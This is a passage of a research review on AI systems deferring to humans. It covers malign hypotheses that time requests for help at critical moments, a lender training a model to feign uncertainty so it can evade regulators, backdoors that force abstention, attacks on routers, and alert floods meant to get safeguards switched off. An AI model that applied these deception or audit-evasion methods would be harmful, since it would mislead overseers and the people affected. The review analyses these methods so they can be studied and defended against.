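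There may also be many malign hypotheses. Christiano imagined N hypotheses of which one is right, with each of the others breaking ranks on a different decision, so that the learner has to ask on all N. In the same discussion, Cohen thought this unlikely. Malign hypotheses gain nothing by taking turns, he argued, and many of them would pick the same few moments because some moments matter more than others. This eases the worry about the number of requests but does nothing for the worry about timing, since it places the requests at the moments that matter most. (Cohen and Demski also disagree about whether a request carries enough information to be dangerous as a message, which is a separate issue.)

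A more basic reply is that malign hypotheses of this kind would never have enough weight to get on the list. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, consider whether a predictor might assign high probability to the hypothesis that intelligent beings are broadcasting its data and will one day insert a well-timed "mistake". They argue that this explanation is needlessly complicated, because the beings would have to pick our world from some range of important worlds. A hypothesis that picked from the same range directly, without any beings, would be simpler and fit the data equally well.

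If Cohen and Hutter are right, a pure imitator is much less likely to time its requests badly on purpose, but not much less likely to do so by accident. Benign hypotheses disagree most in situations that the learner has rarely seen, and on the road these include emergencies. Even if C is just a wrong guess about how people behave on ice, the car would still ask at the worst time.

### What carries over to neural networks

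Cohen's claim that the learner discards a dissenting hypothesis that is wrong requires an explicit list of hypotheses with weights. His proposal for advance warning needs the same list, at least in the version where the system checks for disagreement ahead of time. A neural network normally has one set of parameters and gives one answer. If it asks for help at a bad moment and receives a correction, further training adjusts the whole network, and no theorem guarantees that this removes whatever caused the request. Hubinger makes the same point about training a single network to ask when unsure, because the guarantee comes from keeping many models and acting only when they agree.

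The reply about copying a badly placed human requires only accurate imitation, not a list, so it also applies to neural networks. The weakness Demski found in it applies to them too.

Engineers could train 100 networks and let the system act only when they agree. Demski expects this to cost about 100 times as much, and both he and Hubinger expect networks from the same training process to have the same faults. Cohen accepts that nobody yet knows how to get a varied set of hypotheses out of a neural network, but thinks the problem may be solvable. *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) makes a related proposal to restrain reinforcement-learning agents with the principle "Don't do anything I mightn't do", but it too is still impractical to compute.

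*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) offers the closest thing to a consensus algorithm for today's generative models. The method takes several models and a number s, which is how many of them the engineer assumes are safe. It picks a model at random, draws an output from it, and compares the probabilities that all the models assign to that output. The lower the s smallest probabilities are relative to the average across all the models, the more likely the method is to reject the output and try again. After R rejections, it abstains.

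With A, B and C as the models, s = 1 and a single attempt, the method abstains 70% of the time, as often as Cohen's learner asks. Kalai and colleagues note that an adversary can force abstention when s = 1. A dissenter that put all its probability on some third action could do so every time. With s = 2, the method abstains 35% of the time with one attempt and about 0.5% of the time with five. The same dissenter could then force abstention only about 3% of the time with five attempts.

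This stops any single model from blocking an output, but the engineer must now trust two of the three models, and the guarantee allows up to R times the average risk of the safest two, here five times. Harmless language models may also agree too little for the method to produce much output. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) argues that an adversary who controls the unsafe models sharply weakens the scheme, and proposes excluding models that prove unsafe for a particular task. Kalai and colleagues count abstention as safe by definition, so their guarantee, like Cohen's, doesn't cover harm from stopping at a bad time.

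### Asking a mentor

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) relies on similarity between situations instead of Bayesian weights. At each step the agent sees a situation and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. Every action has some chance of avoiding catastrophe, and the agent tries to maximise the product of these chances rather than their average. An agent that is 99.9% safe at each step also averages 99.9%, but it has only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 steps. Regret here is the mentor's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the agent's.

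The agent never learns how risky an action was. It relies on an assumption called local generalization, which says that if the mentor's action was safe in one situation, it is nearly as safe in a similar one. If m(x) is the mentor's action in situation x, and μ(x, a) is the chance that action a avoids catastrophe there, then

|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L × (distance between x and x′)

for some constant L.

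Plaut and colleagues prove that if an agent asks for help on a vanishing share of steps, its worst-case regret approaches 1, which means catastrophe is nearly certain even with a perfectly safe mentor. The proof divides the possible situations into many small sections and lets the safe action vary independently between them. The agent can't ask about every section, so it has to guess in the rest, and the small risks add up over many steps.

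The result is much better if the mentor's way of acting belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn and the inputs meet some technical conditions. At each step, the agent asks for help at random with some probability, which teaches it how the mentor behaves. It also asks whenever the situation is too far from every earlier one in which the mentor took the action the agent is considering. Over T steps, with n numbers describing each situation, regret shrinks roughly like T^(−1/(2n+1)), and the number of requests grows roughly like T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)).

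The exponent for requests is always below 1, so the share of steps on which the agent asks falls towards zero, but slowly. Over a million steps, the coin alone makes the agent ask on 10% of steps when n = 1 and on 72% when n = 10. For a camera image, n would be much larger, because an image takes far more than ten numbers to describe.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends this to agents that must also earn rewards where some steps are irreversible. In its example, an agent chooses between two actions, one that leads to high reward forever and one that leads to low reward forever. An agent that learned only by trial and error would have to gamble. With a mentor, both the regret and the number of requests grow roughly as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), so both shrink towards zero as a share of T. For a million steps and n = 10,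 the coin's share of steps falls from 72% to 53%. The paper describes the bounds as only barely sublinear when n is large, and says the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. The algorithm also needs a perfect way of detecting unfamiliar situations, which nobody has.

The theorems don't require a perfect mentor. They guarantee only that the agent will do nearly as well as the mentor, so an agent with a reckless mentor will tend to be reckless too. Plaut and colleagues say that dangerous applications need a mentor who is almost always safe, and that without one it may be better to avoid the application.

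The assumptions about availability are much stronger. The mentor follows a fixed policy that depends only on the situation, answers every request, and answers before the agent has to act, so the model excludes mentors who are asleep, busy with another request or still working out the situation. An engineer could include the mentor's alertness in the description of the situation, but whenever the mentor was drowsy, the theorem would then compare the agent with a drowsy mentor, much as in Cohen's first reply.

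Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that a mentor may not always be available. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) studies an agent that has no mentor but can decline to act when a situation looks unfamiliar, which helps only where doing nothing is safe.

### What a count of requests leaves out

Cohen's theorem limits a sum over all steps, which is the same whether a burst of requests comes on a quiet afternoon or in the middle of an emergency. Plaut's bounds also count requests without regard to timing. Demski similarly warns that even a very low error rate might allow someone to place an error at a very important time.

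Limiting the number of requests does limit the total harm if something else limits the harm from each one. The agent in the 2024 paper asks at least 100,000 times on average over a million steps, even with n = 1. If each request carried a one-in-100,000 chance of catastrophe, perhaps because it startled someone, 100,000 requests would bring the overall chance to about 63%. The regret in the theorem would still be low, because the theorem assigns requests no risk beyond that of the mentor's action. A hypothesis that could control when the agent asks might cause a catastrophe with a single request.

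Plaut's algorithms make some requests by coin flip, ignoring both the situation and the agent's past, so nobody can control when they happen. They make others when a situation is unfamiliar, so anyone who controls the agent's inputs can trigger a request by showing it something strange. One version of the theorem allows an adversary to choose every input, and the guarantee still holds, but only because the mentor answers equally well at any time.

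Random timing may be less of a drawback than it seems. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026) studies a learner with a fixed budget of queries that faces the worst possible sequence of cases, and proves that no adaptive schedule can beat asking with the same probability at every step. According to the paper, asking more often about difficult inputs has practical benefits outside that worst case. A purely random schedule with a small budget would also miss most of the emergencies in which a human could have helped.

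## Deferrals made to order by operators and outsiders

Outsiders usually force deferrals by tampering with a system's inputs, which often raises the number of deferrals, sometimes enormously. An operator can instead build deferrals in during training and leave their number almost unchanged, so an auditor has to check whether the model is actually uncertain when it defers.

### A lender that avoids saying no

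*Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical lender that doesn't want certain applicants. Refusing them openly could attract a regulator's attention, so the lender trains its model to give low-confidence predictions for them. The lender's ordinary rule for uncertain cases then sends them to a slow review with extra demands, which the lender hopes will make them give up. The regulator sees few refusals and a model that seems careful.

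The training method, called Mirage, teaches the model in the usual way for most applicants, to put as much probability as it can on the right answer. For the targeted group, it teaches the model to report a fixed, low confidence that still favours the right answer. In the lending experiment, the model predicted whether a borrower would repay, and its target for this group was 60% for the right answer and 40% for the wrong one. If a lender reviewed every application on which its model was less than, say, 70% confident, nearly everyone in the group would go to review.

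The group in that experiment was people under 35 with credit scores below 600 who wanted a loan for home improvements. They made up 2.16% of the 9,000 test cases, or about 194 people. The model was correct on 93.61% of them before the tampering and 93.73% afterwards.

An accuracy audit would miss this even if it covered this exact group, because it compares the model's answers with what happened, and the answers have hardly changed. The lender also loses nothing by keeping the answers right, since it can still see which of the people it is delaying would probably have repaid. When Rabanser and colleagues removed the lean towards the right answer and aimed for an even split, accuracy in the group fell to 51%, which an accuracy audit would easily detect.

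A regulator who counted reviews as well as refusals for each group would see that some people wait more often than others. The count wouldn't show whether the lender had a good reason, since some groups really are harder to predict.

### Checking whether the doubt is genuine

Calibration helps with this question. At 60% confidence, the doctored model should be correct for roughly 116 of the 194 people in the targeted group, but it is correct for 182.

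The usual summary measure of calibration is the expected calibration error. An auditor sorts the predictions into bins by confidence and finds the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share of right answers, then averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of predictions in its bin. Rabanser and colleagues calculated this error on five datasets, before and after the tampering, along with the gap in the one bin where Mirage had put the targeted cases.

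| Task | Targeted group (share of test cases) | Accuracy before and after | Calibration error before and after | Gap in the targeted bin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic points in three classes | A rectangle inside one class (5.31%) | 97.62%, 97.58% | 0.033, 0.091 | 0.372 |
| Photographs in 20 categories (CIFAR-100) | Willows, among the trees (1.00%) | 83.98%, 83.92% | 0.066, 0.182 | 0.585 |
| Age group from a face (UTKFace) | White men (22.92%) | 56.91%, 56.98% | 0.067, 0.173 | 0.329 |
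| Loan repayment (Credit) | The young home improvers (2.16%) | 91.71%, 91.78% | 0.009, 0.029 | 0.114 |
| Income above $50,000 (Adult) | Married people in professional jobs (8.39%) | 85.02%, 84.93% | 0.011, 0.023 | 0.092 |

The tampering changed overall accuracy by at most a tenth of a percentage point but at least doubled the calibration error in every case. An auditor could still easily set the wrong limit on that error, because the right limit depends on the task. No model is perfectly calibrated, and Rabanser and colleagues suggest tolerating an expected calibration error of perhaps 0.01 to 0.03. With a limit of 0.03, the tampered loan and income models would both pass, and the two image models would fail even without tampering.

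The audit that Rabanser and colleagues propose checks each bin separately, which makes the tampering easier to see. But averaging within a bin can still hide part of the problem. For the targeted loan applicants, the model's confidence was about 60% and its accuracy about 94%, a gap of 34 points, yet the gap for their whole bin was only 11 points. This is probably because the bin also included people about whom the model was genuinely unsure. Two such people for every targeted one would produce a gap of about 11 points. An auditor could see the full gap by checking the targeted group's calibration alone, but would first have to suspect that group.

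The operator can also make the tampering harder to detect by lowering confidence less. On the loan data, raising the target confidence from 60% to 90% cut the gap in the bin from 0.114 to 0.042. But it also made the attack less useful, because the overlap between the targeted group's confidence scores and everyone else's rose from 12% to 49%. A threshold that sent the group to review would therefore send many other people too.

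### Proving the result without revealing the model

An auditor who simply asked for confidence scores would have to trust the lender to report them truthfully. The lender could send scores from an older, cleaner model or make them up. Handing over the model would solve this, but lenders regard their models as trade secrets. Rabanser and colleagues use a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method that lets one party convince another that a statement about hidden data is true while revealing nothing else about the data. Their audit, Confidential Guardian, has four steps:

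1. The auditor collects reference data, which are cases with known outcomes, and publishes a limit for the calibration gap.
2. The lender commits to its model. This works like sealing it in an envelope, since the lender can no longer change the model and the auditor can't read it. For each reference case, the lender proves that the score came from the sealed model.
3. The lender proves that it put each case in the right bin, and keeps hidden totals of the number of cases, their confidence and the right answers.
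4. The lender proves whether the gap in every bin is below the limit. The auditor learns only whether the model passed.

The second step would not be enough on its own. Rabanser and colleagues prove that for any standard feed-forward network, someone can build another that gives identical outputs except in a chosen range of inputs, where it shifts the scores by a chosen amount. The new network would calculate its misleadingly low confidence scores correctly, so they would pass a proof of correct calculation. A proof that the lender had trained the model properly would rule this out, but current methods can produce one only for simple models. The calibration test avoids this problem by comparing the scores with real outcomes.

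The proof covers only the model sealed in the envelope, and a lender might use a different one for its customers. To rule this out, the lender would also have to prove that each applicant's score came from the sealed model. The same kind of proof can do this, but it adds computation to every decision.

The time and communication that the proof requires depend heavily on the size of the model. On a laptop, the proof took 0.42 seconds and 2.79 megabytes of communication per case for the loan model, and 0.73 seconds and 4.84 megabytes for the income model. Checking all 9,000 loan cases one after another would therefore take about an hour and 25 gigabytes. For the face model, Rabanser and colleagues estimate 333 seconds and 1.27 gigabytes per case, or 18 days and 6 terabytes for its 4,741 test images. An annual audit of a lender's small model looks practical, but an audit of a large image model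 would need many machines or far fewer cases.

### What the audit can miss

The audit can measure calibration only where it has reference data. Rabanser and colleagues tested this limit by removing a growing share of the targeted cases from that data, and detection became less reliable on every dataset. With all the targeted cases removed, the signal was much weaker, but the model still looked slightly underconfident. This is probably because a network's confidence changes gradually, so the tampering also affected similar cases.

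A small group can be nearly absent from the data even if nobody removes it. In a reference set of 500 loans, the young home improvers would contribute about 11 people. Rabanser and colleagues mention smaller reference sets as one way to make audits of large models practical, but a set of 100 photographs would contain about one willow. An auditor is therefore most likely to miss a small group in the models that take the most resources to audit.

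Who collects the data also matters. A lender already has suitable records, so using them is cheaper, but the auditor then has to trust the lender to include the people it may be mistreating. New data that the auditor collects cost more but are harder for the lender to tamper with.

Rabanser and colleagues say that a failed audit should lead to further investigation and isn't evidence of tampering by itself. Models often become miscalibrated for innocent reasons. An innocent failure may be just as bad for the applicants, since they wait for no good reason either way.

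Checking calibration also can't help if the operator makes the model's uncertainty justified. A lender could stop collecting some of the information that predicts repayment in one group. Its model's uncertainty about those people would then be warranted, and the model could pass the audit with perfect calibration. Rabanser and colleagues discuss a related method, tampering with the training data, and note that it is harder to control and may lower accuracy. An ordinary accuracy audit can find lower accuracy in one group, so it makes sense to run both audits.

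### Attackers who want the model to abstain

Outsiders can't retrain the lender's model, but they may be able to alter its inputs or slip examples into its training data. Most research on such attacks focuses on wrong answers and treats abstention as a defence. In *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining*, Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2021) prove that when a two-class classifier abstains on a wider range of inputs, its error under attack falls but its error on ordinary inputs rises, however its designers choose the range.

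The result depends on what counts as an error. On ordinary inputs, Al Makdah and colleagues count an abstention as an error because the classifier hasn't classified the input. Under attack they don't, because the classifier has avoided a wrong answer. By this measure, a classifier that abstains on everything is perfectly robust. The measure makes sense if the attacker wants a stop sign to be classified as a speed limit sign, but an attacker who wants the classifier to abstain would count the same abstentions as successes.

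Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2021), in *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors*, studied this second kind of attacker. The attack targets a classifier with a certifier, a program that tries to prove that no small change to an input could have changed the answer. The system uses the answer if the proof succeeds, and otherwise abstains and turns to a fallback, which might be a human.

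The attack plants a backdoor, a hidden reaction to a particular mark, which in these experiments was a small white square in the corner of an image. The attacker either supplies the trained model, as an outside contractor might, or adds a few marked images with random labels to the training data. The model learns nothing stable about marked images, so the certifier usually can't prove anything about them. The model behaves normally on unmarked images, so a buyer who tests it sees nothing wrong.

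With handwritten digits and ordinary training, marked examples equal to 1% of the training data cut the share of marked images that could be certified from 88.3% to 3.5%, though in another run of the same set-up the share was 15.6%. Half as many marked examples still cut the share to 8.9%. The certified share of unmarked images fell by only about one percentage point. The attack also worked on German traffic signs, where the certified share of marked images fell from 47.3% to 13.1% with ordinary training and from 83.0% to 40.8% with training designed to make certificates easier to obtain.

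An attacker who supplies the model can do something even closer to the lender's trick. Lorenz and colleagues trained a model that read 98.6% of marked digits correctly, as a test on unmarked digits would lead people to expect. But when the certifier had to allow for the largest changes they tested, it could not certify any of those answers, so the system would abstain on all of them even though nearly all were correct.

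In one setting, the attack by bad training data mostly failed to cause abstention. With training designed for certification and the largest allowed changes, the certifier still issued certificates for 93.6% of marked digits. These certificates guarantee that an answer is stable, but not that it is correct. The models trained this way classified only 8.8% of marked digits correctly on average, slightly worse than guessing among ten digits.

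Lorenz and colleagues tried three existing defences against backdoors. Two search for signs that a mark pushes the model towards a particular label, and they found nothing because this backdoor doesn't favour any label. The third removes parts of the network that ordinary images rarely use. After it removed three quarters of the units in one layer, the certifier could certify 38.0% of marked images, compared with 90.8% of unmarked ones.

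Most of these networks were small, because certifiers work poorly on large ones. On a larger traffic-sign network, the certified share was only 20% for unmarked images and fell to 10% for marked ones. The attack can cause fewer additional abstentions in a system that already abstains on four cases out of five, but few people would want to run such a system.

The harm from the abstentions depends on the fallback. Lorenz and colleagues describe an app store that scans every submission for malware and sends doubtful ones to human reviewers. An attacker could hide the mark in a code library that many apps use. If the store received 10,000 such submissions and the digit results carried over, the number needing review would rise from about 1,200 to about 9,700. A person takes roughly a thousand times as long as a model to classify something, so the queue would soon delay new apps and security updates.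 Lorenz and colleagues conclude that a fallback must be able to handle the system's full load, which defeats much of the purpose of having a model when the fallback is a person.

### Sending cases to the wrong expert

When a system chooses among several experts, an attacker can also target that choice. In two-stage learning to defer, engineers first train the model and the experts, then train a separate router that decides who gets each case. *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer* covers attacks on the router alone. The attacker slightly changes the input, and the analysis assumes that every expert would still give the same answer, so any loss of accuracy comes from misrouted cases.

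In the main experiment, the system sorted photographs into 100 categories with the help of three simulated experts. Each expert was right 94% of the time on its own categories. The third covered only a few categories, and the attacker knew this. Without an attack, the system sorted 72.8% of the photographs correctly. When the attacker steered photographs to the third expert, accuracy fell to 13.4%.

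The paper also proposes a defence called SARD, which adds a penalty during training if a small change to an input could shift the router's scores by a lot. The paper proves that, under some technical conditions, a router that does well on this training objective also does well at sending cases to the right expert under attack. The table compares SARD with the undefended systems on three tasks. The last column gives the worst result when the attacker picked which expert should receive the cases.

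| Task and measure | Router | No attack | Attack towards any wrong choice | Attack towards a chosen expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, accuracy | Undefended | 72.8% | 17.2% | 13.4% |
| | SARD | 67.0% | 49.8% | 62.1% |
| House prices, error (lower is better) | Undefended | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.41 |
| | SARD | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| Finding objects in images, precision score | Undefended | 44.4 | 9.7 | 17.4 |
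| | SARD | 43.9 | 39.0 | 39.5 |

When there is no attack, SARD lowers accuracy by 5.8 points on the photographs and hardly at all on two of the other tasks. On the photographs, it raises accuracy by 32.6 points under attacks that don't target a particular expert, so it improves average accuracy only if such attacks affect more than about 15% of cases. Average accuracy may be the wrong measure, though, because an attacker will probably choose the cases where a mistake does the most damage.

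These experts were simulations or other models, so the numbers don't show how a human expert would respond to a run of unsuitable cases. A radiologist who suddenly received dozens of skin photographs would presumably complain, unless they were an accomplice being paid for each case. The total number of deferrals might then stay the same while the accomplice's share grew, so the operator would need to track each expert's workload.

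### A loud attack and a quiet one

*ConfGuard* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) measures the effects of forced deferral. It presents a safeguard for a language-model agent that schedules maintenance from sensor readings. A separate model estimates how many more cycles an engine can run, and the agent uses this estimate to decide whether to order a repair. An attacker who interferes with the sensors could make a healthy engine look worn out or a failing one look healthy.

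The safeguard relies on the fact that an engine's remaining life never goes up and goes down by at most one cycle for each cycle the engine runs. If a new estimate departs too far from the engine's recent history, the system passes the decision to a human planner. The operator sets a target for how often this should happen when nothing is wrong. With a target of at most 5%, the system escalated 2.7% of 10,196 stretches of sensor data from 100 simulated jet engines.

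The safeguard works well against a single covert attempt to cause a wrong decision. With a simpler check that only asks whether the estimate lies in a plausible range, an attacker could trigger a needless repair in 52.9% of the stretches from healthy engines without being noticed. The new check reduces this to 4.6%. (A patient attacker who shifts the estimates a little at a time does much better, reaching 63.8%.)

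Arunkumar and colleagues then considered an attacker who only wants to trigger the safeguard, regardless of the decision. This attacker forced the system to abstain on 96.1% of queries. If each escalation takes a planner half an hour at $90 an hour, as the researchers assume, the attack costs the operator about $43 per decision and produces no useful maintenance. For 1,000 decisions, the planners' work would rise from about 14 hours to 480.

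They don't defend against this attack, but they argue that it is easy to notice. An attacker who wants a wrong repair order has to stay hidden, while one who forces abstention on nearly every query alerts the operator. The safeguard's normal abstention rate is also known, so a much higher rate across the whole fleet is evidence of an attack. They propose turning this into a formal statistical test and limiting how many escalations each engine can cause, but they haven't tried either.

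The argument is convincing for a flood of escalations but weaker for an attacker who wants to delay only a few decisions. If someone forced an escalation every time for one of the 100 engines, the fleet's rate would rise by about one percentage point, from 2.7% to 3.7%, which is still below the 5% target. Watching each engine separately would reveal that attack, but a subtler one could go unnoticed because the normal rate varies a good deal between engines. With no attack, the average engine escalated 2.3% of its data, and one engine in ten escalated 7.6% or more, so an attack that kept one engine at 7% would be hard to distinguish from normal variation.

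Similarly, the lender in Rabanser and colleagues' scenario could send every young applicant for a home improvement loan to review and raise its overall review rate by at most 2.2 percentage points. A broad attack shows up in the number of deferrals, but finding a narrow one requires checking whether particular deferrals were justified.

Noticing a flood also doesn't stop it. The planners still have to work through the queue, with whatever delays and mistakes that brings, or the operator has to let the agent act without them. Arunkumar and colleagues remark that operators switch monitoring systems off because of false alarms. An attacker might therefore use a flood to get the safeguard switched off, then target the decisions it protected with a second attack that is harder to notice. The study didn't test this.

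### When the option to abstain discourages cheating

Abstention can also make a system harder to manipulate. *When In Doubt, Abstain* (Alkarmi, Huang and Liu, 2025) analyses applicants who want a classifier to accept them. They can make themselves look more qualified than they are, for instance by padding a CV, but they can't change their actual qualifications. The decision maker announces a rule first, and the applicants then decide whether cheating is worth the effort.

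One of their results, which holds for any classifier, is that having the option to abstain never leaves the decision maker worse off if it chooses when to abstain as well as possible, even when applicants cheat. This is because the decision maker could always choose never to abstain, which would leave it exactly where it started.

A simple example shows how abstention can discourage cheating. Suppose applicants' true scores are spread evenly from −2 to 2, and those above 0 are qualified. Getting a yes is worth 1 to an applicant, and raising one's score takes effort worth the square of the increase, so nobody will raise it by more than 1. Without abstention, everyone between −1 and 0 raises their score to 0 and gets in, so a quarter of all applicants are accepted by mistake.

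If the decision maker instead abstains on every score between −1 and 1, an applicant needs a score of at least 1 for a yes. No unqualified applicant is willing to cheat enough to reach that score, so none of them cheat. The decision maker then abstains on the quarter of applicants who score between −1 and 0. If each abstention counts as 0.3 of a mistake, the decision maker's average loss falls from 0.25 to 0.075.

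This improvement makes the qualified applicants between 0 and 1 worse off. They could previously get a yes by being honest, but now they have to exaggerate to get past the region where the system abstains. Like the cheats before them, they are a quarter of all applicants and raise their scores by the same amounts. The total amount of exaggeration is therefore unchanged, but it now comes entirely from people who deserved a yes. Alkarmi and colleagues measure the decision maker's loss and the cheating by unqualified people, and neither measure includes this harm to qualified applicants.

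The benefit also depends on how easy it is to cheat. If people are willing to raise their scores by up to 3 points instead of 1, the best rule for the decision maker still halves the share of applicants who are unqualified and cheat, from 50% to 25%. But each of them has to exaggerate much more, and total exaggeration by unqualified people rises by a quarter. If cheating takes almost no effort, abstention hardly helps the decision maker. Alkarmi and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with some randomness in who was qualified, but they didn't test it on real applicants.

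In their model, an abstention is worth no more to an applicant than a refusal, which is why abstention works as a deterrent. This assumption holds for a spammer who wants a message delivered or a job seeker who wants an interview, but not for someone who wants to tie up an app store's reviewers or a maintenance planner, because that person gains from every abstention. The dishonest lender relies on the same assumption, since its plan works only if applicants sent to review fare about as badly as those turned down.

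## Handing over control at a bad moment: the evidence from driving

Real cars do hand control back too late, like the car in Demski's thought experiment that asks for feedback just as it needs to swerve. Researchers have timed thousands of drivers taking over from automation, and US investigators have examined hundreds of crashes. Nobody has shown that any of these cars chose a bad moment on purpose, so the evidence mostly indicates how much harm bad timing can do by itself.

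Engineers grade driving automation by level. A Level 2 system steers and controls the speed while the driver watches the road and steps in whenever necessary, often without any request from the car. A Level 3 system drives by itself in some conditions. The driver may look away but must take over when the car asks. (Driverless taxis, whose remote assistants only give advice, are Level 4 and don't need a driver who is ready to take over.)

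### From the alert to stable control

A driver who is reading a message on their phone when a Level 3 car signals them to take over has to notice the alert, look up at the road, put down the phone, and get their hands to the wheel and their feet to the pedals. They also have to work out where the other cars are, how fast they are approaching, and why the automation has reached its limit. Then they brake or steer, and they may need several corrections to bring the car under stable control. Some of these steps overlap.

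Most studies measure only part of this sequence. Takeover time usually runs from the request, or from the appearance of the hazard, to the driver's first deliberate action. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, reports that researchers generally count an action as deliberate if the driver turns the steering wheel more than 2 degrees or presses the brake pedal more than 10%. A driver who brakes hard without looking can therefore record a very short takeover time.

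*Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) found that drivers who were more aware of the situation looked up and switched the driving mode sooner. Awareness explained little about when they later took their first deliberate action, which depended more on how much mental capacity they had to spare. Camera footage of a driver's eyes returning to the road is therefore not enough to establish that the driver is ready.

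### How long drivers take

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) is the largest synthesis, combining 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The studies reported 520 average takeover times for different conditions, which ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and had a mean of 2.72 seconds. The longest came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown, so it reflects how long people will wait more than how fast they can act.

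Many of the studies compared two conditions directly, which gives better evidence about causes.

| Comparison | Average change in takeover time |
|---|---|
| More time available, against less | +1.35 s |
| Holding a device, against not holding one | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand, against alert (few studies) | +1.19 s |
| Hands-free visual task, against no task | +0.29 s |
| Some request to take over, against none | −0.58 s |
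| Second takeover, against the first | −1.00 s |
| Request by sound, against a visual one only (few studies) | −1.41 s |

Drivers with more time take longer to take over because they use it to check their mirrors and adjust their position. A short takeover time may therefore be a sign of danger, and several of the studies found that fast responses came with harsh braking or steering. A newer analysis of 51 studies, *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, also finds that alerts shorten takeover time, by 64.7%, and that head-up displays shorten it by 14.8%. The two analyses have opposite results for traffic, which lengthens takeover time in the older one and shortens it in the newer.

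Averages are a poor guide to safety here, because the slowest drivers are the most likely to crash. Zhang and colleagues make this point and say that their results can't determine how much time is safe. Their average also leaves out people who never responded, and only five of the 129 studies used real cars.

In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) measured how long drivers took to resume control when nothing was urgent. They observed 26 people aged 20 to 52 in a simulator at 70 mph, with and without a distracting task (Eureka, *Takeover time in driverless cars crucial to safety*). The drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, long enough at that speed to travel about 60 metres and 800 metres respectively. The slowest might have been much quicker in an emergency, but a designer who planned for the average takeover time would leave some people with too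 little time even on a quiet road.

### The seconds after the first response

A driver who has started to brake can still be getting closer to a crash. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers on real roads, mostly in North America. They removed takeovers where the driver only wanted to turn, change lanes or stop at a junction, which left 6,206.

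Wang and Zhou's main measure of danger was time to collision, the gap to the vehicle in front divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. With a gap of 30 metres and a closing speed of 10 metres per second, it is 3 seconds. In 2,031 takeovers, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the automation switched off. In 78.5% of these, the minimum time to collision was lower in the five seconds after the automation switched off than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average time to collision reached its minimum about 1.2 seconds after the automation switched off. Wang and Zhou estimate that half of the closing conflicts were over within about 2.1 seconds, but about a quarter lasted more than five.

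The reason is partly mechanical. If the closing speed is c and the gap is s, time to collision rises only when the car decelerates relative to the one in front at more than c²/s. In the example above this is 100/30, or 3.3 metres per second squared, which is firm braking. If the driver only touches the pedal lightly, that counts as a response, but time to collision keeps falling.

These figures don't show that taking over caused the danger. The drivers may well have stepped in because things were getting worse, and the automation might have done no better. The drivers are also not a random sample, because they used equipment based on openpilot, driver-assistance software that people install in their own cars. However, factory-fitted systems were driving in about two thirds of the clips.

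Liang and colleagues separate the time a driver needs to respond from a buffer for completing the manoeuvre. In the studies they compared, the average takeover time was 2.65 seconds, and the recommended time budgets left another 6 seconds on average. In those 8.65 seconds, a car at 70 mph travels 270 metres. But a driver who gets a request too early may take it for a false alarm.

Some cars give drivers almost no time to take over. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* tested two real cars in situations where their steering assistance failed to keep them in the lane. One alerted the driver to take over an average of 0.56 seconds before leaving the lane, and the other 0.47 seconds before. Both times are shorter than the fastest average takeover time in any of the 129 studies.

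### Why rare takeovers find people unprepared

Long before these cars existed, *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explained why people might be bad at taking over. It dealt mainly with operators of chemical plants and power stations, with some examples from aircraft. Designers automate what they can and leave the rest to the operator, including whatever the automation can't handle. The operator therefore takes over when something is already wrong and more skill than usual is needed.

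Automation also removes the practice that maintains this skill. Bainbridge writes that an experienced operator brings a process smoothly to a new level, while an inexperienced one makes it swing above and below the target. An operator who has only watched for years may have become inexperienced again, and may then struggle to tell whether the fault or their own clumsy correction caused a strange reading.

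Even a skilled operator needs to know what the process has been doing before taking control of it. In some plants, operators came in 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for it. An operator who has to act at once has very little information to go on. Watching all the time doesn't solve this, because vigilance studies found that even highly motivated people can't pay effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Having operators write down readings doesn't solve it either, since people can copy numbers without noticing what they are.

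Automation can also hide a developing fault by correcting for it until the fault is beyond control. Bainbridge concludes that the most successful systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may require the most operator training. Demski's distracted autopilot user faces the same problem.

Her paper is an argument supported by earlier studies, not an experiment on drivers. In the second-to-last row of the table above, people were a full second faster at their second takeover, which fits her argument. But the second takeover usually came in the same session, so the result shows that recent practice helps and doesn't measure how far skill fades over months or years. Strauch returned to her paper decades later in *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years* and found that the problems remained.

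Bainbridge's advice depended on how quickly a failure develops. If people have several minutes, they can work out what is happening and shut the process down by hand. If they have only seconds, the response has to be automatic. If no reliable automatic response is possible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she thought nobody should build the system.

### The Autopilot crashes

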